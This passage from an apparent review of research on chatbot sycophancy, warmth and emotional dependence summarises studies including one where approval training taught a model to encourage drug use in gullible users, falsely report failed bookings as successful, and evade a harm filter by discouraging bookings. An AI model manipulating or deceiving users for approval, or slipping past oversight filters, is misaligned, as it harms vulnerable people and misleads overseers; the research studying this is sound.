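Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test whether training on user approval teaches models to manipulate. Repeatedly releasing these models to real people would have been expensive and, in settings like drug use, ethically doubtful.

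The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies marked good or bad, as users mark them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the chatbot answered a batch of simulated users, and a language model estimated how satisfied each user would be. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated as thumbs-downs, then used KTO to update the chatbot for the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

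In the therapy-talk setting, a simulated user describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rates the chatbot's reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote 76,800 opening situations. At first, every simulated user wanted encouragement and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Before training, the model almost always behaved appropriately, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the harmful behaviour and leaving out the consequences. Sometimes it advised users on how to go ahead.

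Similar changes appeared in three other settings. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. It learned to agree with extreme political opinions. It also learned to nudge undecided users into harmful choices, such as taking up smoking, although Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in this last setting was unrealistic.

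In real therapy, many people would value a hard truth over encouragement to relapse, so the researchers ran therapy-talk again with a mixture of users. Some were gameable, meaning that a response that harmed them could lead them to give positive feedback. Their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' notes described independent people, who rated harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and continued to give the rest appropriate advice.

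The model changed its advice according to who would reward it, which is the kind of evidence of intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed looking for. Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produces a reply, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the model's intent.

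### Why the targeted policy wins

To see why training would favour such selective behaviour, suppose a chatbot has 100 users who each score its reply +1 or −1. Ninety-eight give +1 for good advice and −1 for validating a harmful plan. The other two are gameable and do the opposite.

| Policy | Total from 98 users | Total from 2 gameable users | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good advice for everyone | +98 | −2 | 0.96 |
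| Validation for everyone | −98 | +2 | −0.96 |
| Validation only for the gameable users | +98 | +2 | 1.00 |

Training would quickly eliminate validation for everyone. Good advice for everyone scores 0.04 below the maximum, and only the targeted policy, which validates gameable users and gives everyone else good advice, reaches it. This small difference in the average matters because each update acts on particular replies. In a conversation with a gameable user, validation scores two points more than good advice, so training strongly reinforces validation whenever the chatbot can identify such users. On a service with a million users, the targeted policy would give harmful replies to 20,000 people while average satisfaction rose. If the reward measured what was good for users instead, good advice for everyone would score 1.00 and the targeted policy 0.96.

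The example assumes that the chatbot never misjudges a user. Let *t* be the share of gameable users it recognises and *f* the share of other users it wrongly treats as gameable. Each correct identification gains two points over good advice, and each mistake loses two, so the average reward changes by

2 × (0.02*t* − 0.98*f*)

Targeting gameable users would increase the chatbot's reward here only if the share of them it recognised were more than 49 times the share of other users it misjudged. A chatbot that recognised 80% of gameable users would have to misjudge fewer than about 1.6% of the others. If gameable users were rarer, it would need clearer clues to identify them.

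The clues in therapy-talk were unusually clear because the chatbot received a written note about each user's character. Williams and colleagues report that their results hold even if the notes don't describe gameable users as gullible, but chatbots seldom receive any such note about real people. A chatbot that remembers previous conversations could still collect similar information, such as how often someone has asked it to approve a decision.

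### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues expected ordinary precautions to work better than they did. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training, but harmful behaviour in therapy-talk hardly fell, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. A likely reason is that general examples of safe behaviour rarely resemble a conversation with a gameable user, so training on them does little to change the replies that most need to change.

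The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried a simple instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

Some harmful behaviour survived even when the filter could recognise it. In therapy-talk, the chatbot learned from borderline replies that had passed the filter, then wrote plainly harmful ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who gave up on the trip never found out about the error and had no reason to give a bad rating. Such a question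 is also harder for a reviewer to catch than a lie, since it looks harmless by itself.

### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on established benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original model, and the difference disappeared for the model trained with 2% gameable users. The questions in standard tests are phrased the same way for every user and contain none of the clues that trigger the harmful replies, so the chatbot responds as it would to an independent user.

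The safety data made this problem worse because it improved the models' test scores without removing most of the harm in therapy-talk. A developer who relied on the scores would have thought the training had worked. Language models could identify the harmful replies in therapy-talk when given conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators usually don't have access to these.

Manipulation in one setting is also a poor guide to manipulation in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared frontier models across several tasks and found that their rankings did not carry over from one task to the next. A model that manipulates little when selling a product may manipulate more when advising someone in distress. The study found the most extreme rates of manipulation only when the instructions explicitly permitted it, which is unusual in real products.

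### Tests on more models

The main experiments of 2024 used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but their results did not show whether larger models or better safety training would eventually prevent it.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half of the simulated users gameable and measured exploitation as how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (−1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less than every smaller one). But larger models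 exploited them more when users asked for advice about a harmful habit they hadn't yet started (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove larger models' tendency to behave worse. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing from someone's writing style that the person wants approval. This is a concern for general-purpose assistants, which many people in distress use without any instruction telling the model to act as a therapist.

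Safety training also mattered. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited gameable users in therapy-talk about as much as the smallest chat models did. How the models were updated may explain part of the protection. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round, so one rare harmful reply could influence the model if it scored well. The newer study compared five replies to the same message, which mainly reinforces replies the model already gives fairly often.

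Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked did not predict which models would become exploitative. A sycophancy test did in the advice setting, but not in therapy-talk. The models' replies before training also predicted little, since several models that showed no sign of exploitation at the start differed widely in how exploitative they became.

This study also used simulated feedback, and a second language model often disagreed with the ratings used as the reward. At 14 billion parameters, the model is still far smaller than leading models. Together, the two studies show that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it and the model can identify them, but neither shows that real users' ratings have taught a commercial chatbot to manipulate users this way.

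### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users in general. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. A user complained on the company's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and "sometimes even divine". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

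By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, dated 2 May, said the update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

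A small change in how rewards are weighted can make training favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.71 to 0.69. At 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

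Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later described as the wrong call. The trial was a poor test for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the new reward had trained the model to earn. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when its metrics were good.

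The two explanations leave some doubt about how new the thumbs-up reward was. The first describes such ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second presents the reward as new in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first use of an additional reward of this kind. He considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

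The episode is good evidence that approval training can contribute to sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because several things changed at once and only OpenAI could examine them separately. Unlike the behavior in therapy-talk, the flattery was visible to anyone, so users complained within days. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users most likely to believe it, the problem might have lasted much longer.

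### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

Meta's experiment with hearts made replies warmer, and a warmer tone may be harmful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of warmth without using approval ratings. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

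The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed. The abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, which makes the typical effect sound larger than it was.

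Almost any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Using a system prompt to ask a model to be warm also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source, once with the replies rewritten to be warmer and once with them unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. They conclude that the main problem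 is the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

Both findings could be correct. Shi and colleagues retrained only small models, while the cold-style comparison used three much larger ones. Of Ibrahim and colleagues' five models, only the 8-billion-parameter one lost general knowledge, which suggests that almost any retraining degrades small models. For larger models, the cold-style comparison is still the better evidence, and it suggests that warmth is the cause.

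The reply also provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. On its test, the original Llama resisted the user's opinion only 3.7% of the time, so warm training could hardly have lowered that rate. Training that matched the tone to the task, with firm replies to users who wanted agreement, raised the rate to 9.6%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy stayed high in all their experiments and that developers would have to target it explicitly.

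The two studies also disagree about emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, which made their models slightly less sycophantic but usually worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. A frightened person who asks about a drug interaction could get a kind reply that doesn't answer the question.

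A model can become warmer without becoming more compliant. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training four models with a less agreeable persona. The models became safer and their replies became warmer, though their general knowledge declined modestly.

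## Whether warmth and frequent use help people or make them dependent

Even a chatbot that stays accurate and doesn't flatter could harm people who come to rely on it too much. Clinicians and critics of companion apps disagree about how to recognise overreliance. Clinicians see a patient who opens a therapy app every evening as keeping up with treatment, while critics see the same habit as a warning that the person can no longer manage without the product.

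Emotional dependence is a continuing need for the chatbot that brings no benefit or displaces other support. Time spent using the chatbot isn't enough to establish either dependence or recovery. A woman who uses a chatbot for only ten minutes a day may be dependent if those minutes have replaced calls to her sister and she feels no better for it.

### Evidence that could separate treatment from dependence

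Comparisons between heavy and light users can make a harmless chatbot look harmful, because distress itself leads people to use one. They can also make a useless therapy app look helpful, if people who are already recovering keep using it while others give up.

Experiments can avoid both problems. Researchers can randomly assign some people to a product that gets them to do more of a treatment, then check whether their symptoms also improve more. They can vary a chatbot's warmth while keeping the amount of use the same. They can also take the chatbot away. People it was helping should get worse, while people whose other relationships it had crowded out should start to see more of their friends. In any of these designs, researchers need to measure contact with other people as well as symptoms, and follow users for long enough to see whether use tapers off as they recover.

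### More use of a therapy app without more improvement

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested whether a generative chatbot gets people to use CBT materials more and whether their symptoms then fall further. They recruited 540 US adults online who had raised anxiety or depression scores and no therapist. They randomly assigned 322 to the app Limbic Care and 218 to a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises, and later excluded nine people in the workbook group who had seen both the app and the workbook.

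Everyone chose a course on worry, low mood or sleep. The workbook presented the course as text, pictures and blank boxes. The app turned the exercises into conversations. It also offered open-ended chat for emotional support and "guided sessions" that explored a problem before recommending an exercise. The researchers encouraged both groups to use their materials four times a week for six weeks, but paid participants only for answering weekly surveys.

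| Average per person over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in week six | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 (depression) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

People spent nearly four times as long with the app as with the workbook, yet symptoms fell at about the same rate in both groups. Anxiety fell more in the workbook group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and that group had started about a point higher. Unlike Kuta and colleagues' pilot, this trial was large enough for the lack of a difference to be informative. Its confidence intervals imply that any difference after six weeks was probably smaller than one point on either questionnaire. Without a waitlist group, though, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement in either group came from the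 materials.

Within both groups, people who spent more time than the median improved faster, by about 0.15 points a week on the GAD-7. McFadyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the materials worked. But the app greatly increased the time people spent without reducing their symptoms further, so the correlation may largely be due to motivated people being more likely both to persist and to recover. The extra time may also have been less useful. The number of messages people sent in the open-ended chat did not predict improvement, but people who completed more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety. However, those people chose to do the sessions, and the researchers did not correct these exploratory analyses for multiple testing.

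At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Limbic, the company that makes the app, and Limbic's therapists wrote the workbook. The company had little reason to make the workbook a strong competitor, so the app's failure to beat it is fairly credible. The result on use deserves a little more caution. The researchers had planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but switched to minutes because they couldn't track which workbook pages people had viewed. About 10% of the workbook group also printed it out, and their time with the paper copy wasn't counted.

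McFadyen and colleagues call the app's ability to sustain use "intrinsically valuable" for people on waiting lists, because it might keep them in contact with a health service and help detect crises. Either benefit would justify the extra time, but the trial tested neither, since its participants were not waiting for therapy. The trial also doesn't support the critics' fears about heavy use, because the average participant used the app for an hour over six weeks, and use had dropped by three-quarters by the end.

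### How a steering vector sets the degree of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied warmth separately from the amount of use. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They varied how relationship-seeking a model was, meaning how far it invited a social bond by showing emotion, joking, claiming personal experiences or expressing interest in the user's life.

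A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer as it works out a reply. Kirk and colleagues assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They then looked for a single list of numbers, the steering vector *v*, to add to the activations at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

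new activations = original activations + λ*v*

Training adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The multiplier λ sets how strongly *v* is added or subtracted. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Developers can also request warmth in a system prompt, but users can often override that instruction in conversation. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted the steered model's score by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that followed a written persona. This difference matters for a trial because participants who disliked their assigned chatbot could otherwise have changed its behavior.

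The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but participants may still have been responding partly to the chatbot agreeing with them more.

### The four-week trial

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Just over 90% of those who started the conversations finished the trial. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up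 survey about a month later.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two negative ones. All the ratings use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Difference with relationship-seeking models |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
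| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Participants enjoyed the warmer models more and felt closer to them, but did not find them more useful. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found a model, though they noticed whether it remembered them.

People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5). They liked it less at λ = 1, possibly because strong emotion and claims of a life story seem wrong coming from software. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28. A company that adjusted such a model to get better ratings would probably make it warmer, moving it towards the setting that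 produced the most attachment.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he hardly enjoys any more. The trial measured liking through ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting through sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress.

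The warmer models were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. People tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones at about the same rate. Developers who compare replies in single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

Separation distress rose an average of 1.9 points a week across all models, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. But people felt less understood as the weeks went by, and this decline was also faster with the warmer models. In a close human relationship, one would expect attachment and mutual understanding to grow together.

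The rise in distress came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it may be the ordinary sadness of the last day of a course or a holiday. The researchers also let participants say goodbye to the model before its servers shut down, which took extra time for no extra pay, and about 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session study, but on average participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to distant ones.

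A stronger sign of wanting is the increased interest in future AI companionship. Relationship-seeking models raised it by 5.8 points, and emotional conversations by 7.5 points compared with political ones. In the single-session study, neither had a significant effect a month later, which fits the idea that wanting builds up through repetition. But participants were not randomly assigned between the studies, so the difference in results could have other causes.

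### The number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant, because averages can hide people whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more over time but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming.

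They express the effect of warmth on this last pattern as a number needed to harm. This is how many people must have an exposure for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm was 23 for relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones, meaning about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model. Based on the published odds ratio, roughly 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking models and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. When people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model were compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, the rates were roughly 27% and 18%, and the number needed to harm was 11.

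"Harm" is a strong word for what these figures measure. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so someone who found the model slightly duller each week and was slightly sadder to stop would fall into the dependency group. Being in that group doesn't mean that someone neglected friends, lost sleep or used the chatbot compulsively. The trial couldn't have detected compulsive use, since its schedule fixed how often people talked to the model. The researchers also used one-sided tests. With a two-sided test, the result for warmth alone would be borderline significant, although the combined result would remain clear.

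If 21% of people show the pattern even with a chatbot designed to be cold, warmth explains only a small part of it. The rest could come from the routine, the approaching end of the study or ordinary variation in questionnaire answers.

### Better mood without better mental health

Participants who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. On average, relationship-seeking models left them feeling 2.5 points more positive than distant models did, but this advantage shrank over the month.

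Everyone also answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and contact with friends and family before and after the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals rule out an effect of 0.2, the usual standard for a small effect. Four weeks with a warmer chatbot made people more attached to it but did not measurably change their mental health.

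The topic of conversation had a slight effect. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session study, emotional conversations made almost no difference, while political ones left people 0.09 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but kept people from a benefit they could have had from something else. That interpretation depends on the comparison between the two studies, which was not randomised.

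These results don't settle how warm a therapy chatbot should be. The model was not trained to provide therapy and did not take anyone through a course of treatment. The participants came from the general population, so many had few symptoms that could improve. Warmth might still help patients who have exercises to do, as proponents of Therabot hope.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two related studies of emotional use of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, one of ordinary users and one a randomised trial. In the first, software checked more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence, so that no person had to read them. The researchers compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000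 heaviest users on at least one day.

Emotional language was more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it. Yet the two groups gave broadly similar answers in a survey of 4,076 of their members. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. The software could also misclassify ordinary gratitude as dependence. "I couldn't have got through this week without you" might come from someone who needs the chatbot every day, or from someone grateful for help with a difficult tax return.

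In a 28-day trial, 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what they were asked to use ChatGPT for. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The heaviest users, roughly the top tenth, showed more signs of dependence and reported less socialising.

This widely cited finding is correlational, although it comes from a randomised trial. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so people who were already isolated may have spent more. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes.

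The result for voice has a similar weakness, even though participants were randomly assigned to it. Voice users had better emotional well-being than text users after the researchers adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT. But whether people use voice or text can affect how long they talk. If voice encouraged lonely people in particular to talk longer, voice and text users with equal use would no longer be comparable, and the adjustment would undo part of the randomisation. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

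*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion and therapy chatbots, is similarly cautious. It says that dependence has been documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured how much of it chatbots cause in the population as a whole.

### Trials that tried to reduce loneliness

Companion apps most often promise to relieve loneliness, and several trials have now compared them with an alternative. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes one with 296 first-semester university students. Each student did one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with an AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

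The chatbot, Sam, was told to listen actively, validate feelings and express care without judging, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. Students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with either Sam or their human partner. The result therefore can't be due to the chatbot being cold or silent. One possible explanation is that a fellow student might become a real friend, which is especially helpful in the first term at university.

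*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the view that AI companions are inherently addictive, at least for people who start using one for a study.

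A far larger experiment found a harmful effect. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, describes *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a study of 12,365 French adults published by the research network CESifo. For 28 days, half held personal conversations with chatbots while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the others they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and somewhat more depressed. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested to Fortune that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out.

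The three trials may be less contradictory than they seem. A trial with 183 people has a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, while one with 12,365 can detect an effect of about 0.05. The French study would therefore easily detect a small average increase in loneliness that the other two would probably miss. The French result could also be real but too small to make much difference to a typical user. It might still matter if a billion people use chatbots, or if the average includes a few people who become much lonelier.

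In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of use, people felt less lonely after each conversation, but these momentary reductions do not establish a lasting change. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern for mood, which improved after conversations, although mental health did not improve over the month.

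Older people who live alone may benefit for longer. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 such adults, half of whom received an AI care robot. Their loneliness, isolation and depression improved significantly compared with the other half. Interviewees said the robot gave them company and helped restore their daily routine. Osmonbekov also describes a pilot programme in New York that reported less loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot. Talking to a machine may help more when people would otherwise be alone than when it replaces time with friends. But the robot study was small, and the scoping review includes other robot studies that found no significant benefit.

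### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested what happens when people stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty of them. The one-day group made the comparison fairer, because everyone in both groups had agreed to stop and did so at least briefly.

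Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Participants in the two-week group also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Their emotional state, broader psychological well-being and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. However, only 71% of participants answered that survey, and more of the respondents came from the two-week group.

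Emotional conversations can't account for much of this effect. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Asking one's mother about a recipe can lead to a chat, and a chatbot that answers the question removes the reason to call. A chatbot with a completely neutral tone could therefore still have this effect.

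The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people, but not for those who had spent more time with AI each day. This is further evidence that daily minutes are a poor measure of dependence. But participants knew what they had given up, and many probably expected a break from technology to do them good, which could have influenced how they described their social lives. All of them were also willing to stop for $40 a week, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would have refused that offer.

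### Following users for a year

None of these trials kept people on a chatbot for longer than two months, and dependence may take longer to develop. Longer studies observe people who choose how much to use chatbots. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Greater social use also tended to precede greater isolation, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

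If both links are causal, some users could enter a cycle in which loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. The second link is less certain because it appeared for emotional isolation but not for a broader measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory. Average social use of chatbots stayed about the same throughout the year, so any such cycle was not strong enough to raise use across the sample.

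*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users interacted less with other people. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, 439 answered the second, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for the missing 63%, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people didn't return. Some may have made new friends and lost interest in the app, while others may have been too depressed to reply.

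The link with lower well-being may be strongest among people with little other company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions have lower well-being. That contrasts with the encouraging results from older adults who live alone. The difference could come from the products, the users' ages or the study designs. The robot study compared people who received a device with people who didn't, whereas companion users choose their apps, often because they already feel bad.

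Survey measures of use can also include signs of dependence. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) scores the intensity of Character.AI use with seven questions, including one about minutes per day and others about whether people feel out of touch without the chatbots or would be sorry to lose them. Someone who chats for three hours a day out of boredom and someone who chats for twenty minutes but dreads losing the character could get similar scores. If people with high scores have lower well-being, the score alone can't show whether the hours or the attachment is the problem.

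## How often serious harm occurs and who is at risk

Some people have died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot for months, and others have become more delusional while a chatbot agreed with them. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are and how much the chatbots contributed to harm that might have happened anyway.

### How harm can build up over a conversation

Many safety tests score a chatbot's reply to a single alarming message. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that such tests miss the usual pattern, in which people drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks and sometimes hundreds of messages.

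Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him and asks a chatbot about it late at night. His suspicion shapes how he describes the day, and the chatbot, which has only his description, replies that his worry makes sense. He takes this as an outside opinion and writes back with more certainty, and the model bases its next reply partly on that message. If he stays up to continue, the lost sleep can help bring on mania or psychosis if he is prone to them. If he also stops seeing friends, he loses contact with the people most likely to tell him he is wrong.

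Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot as harms that can occur even when no text in the conversation is overtly unsafe. A filter that searches for forbidden content would miss them.

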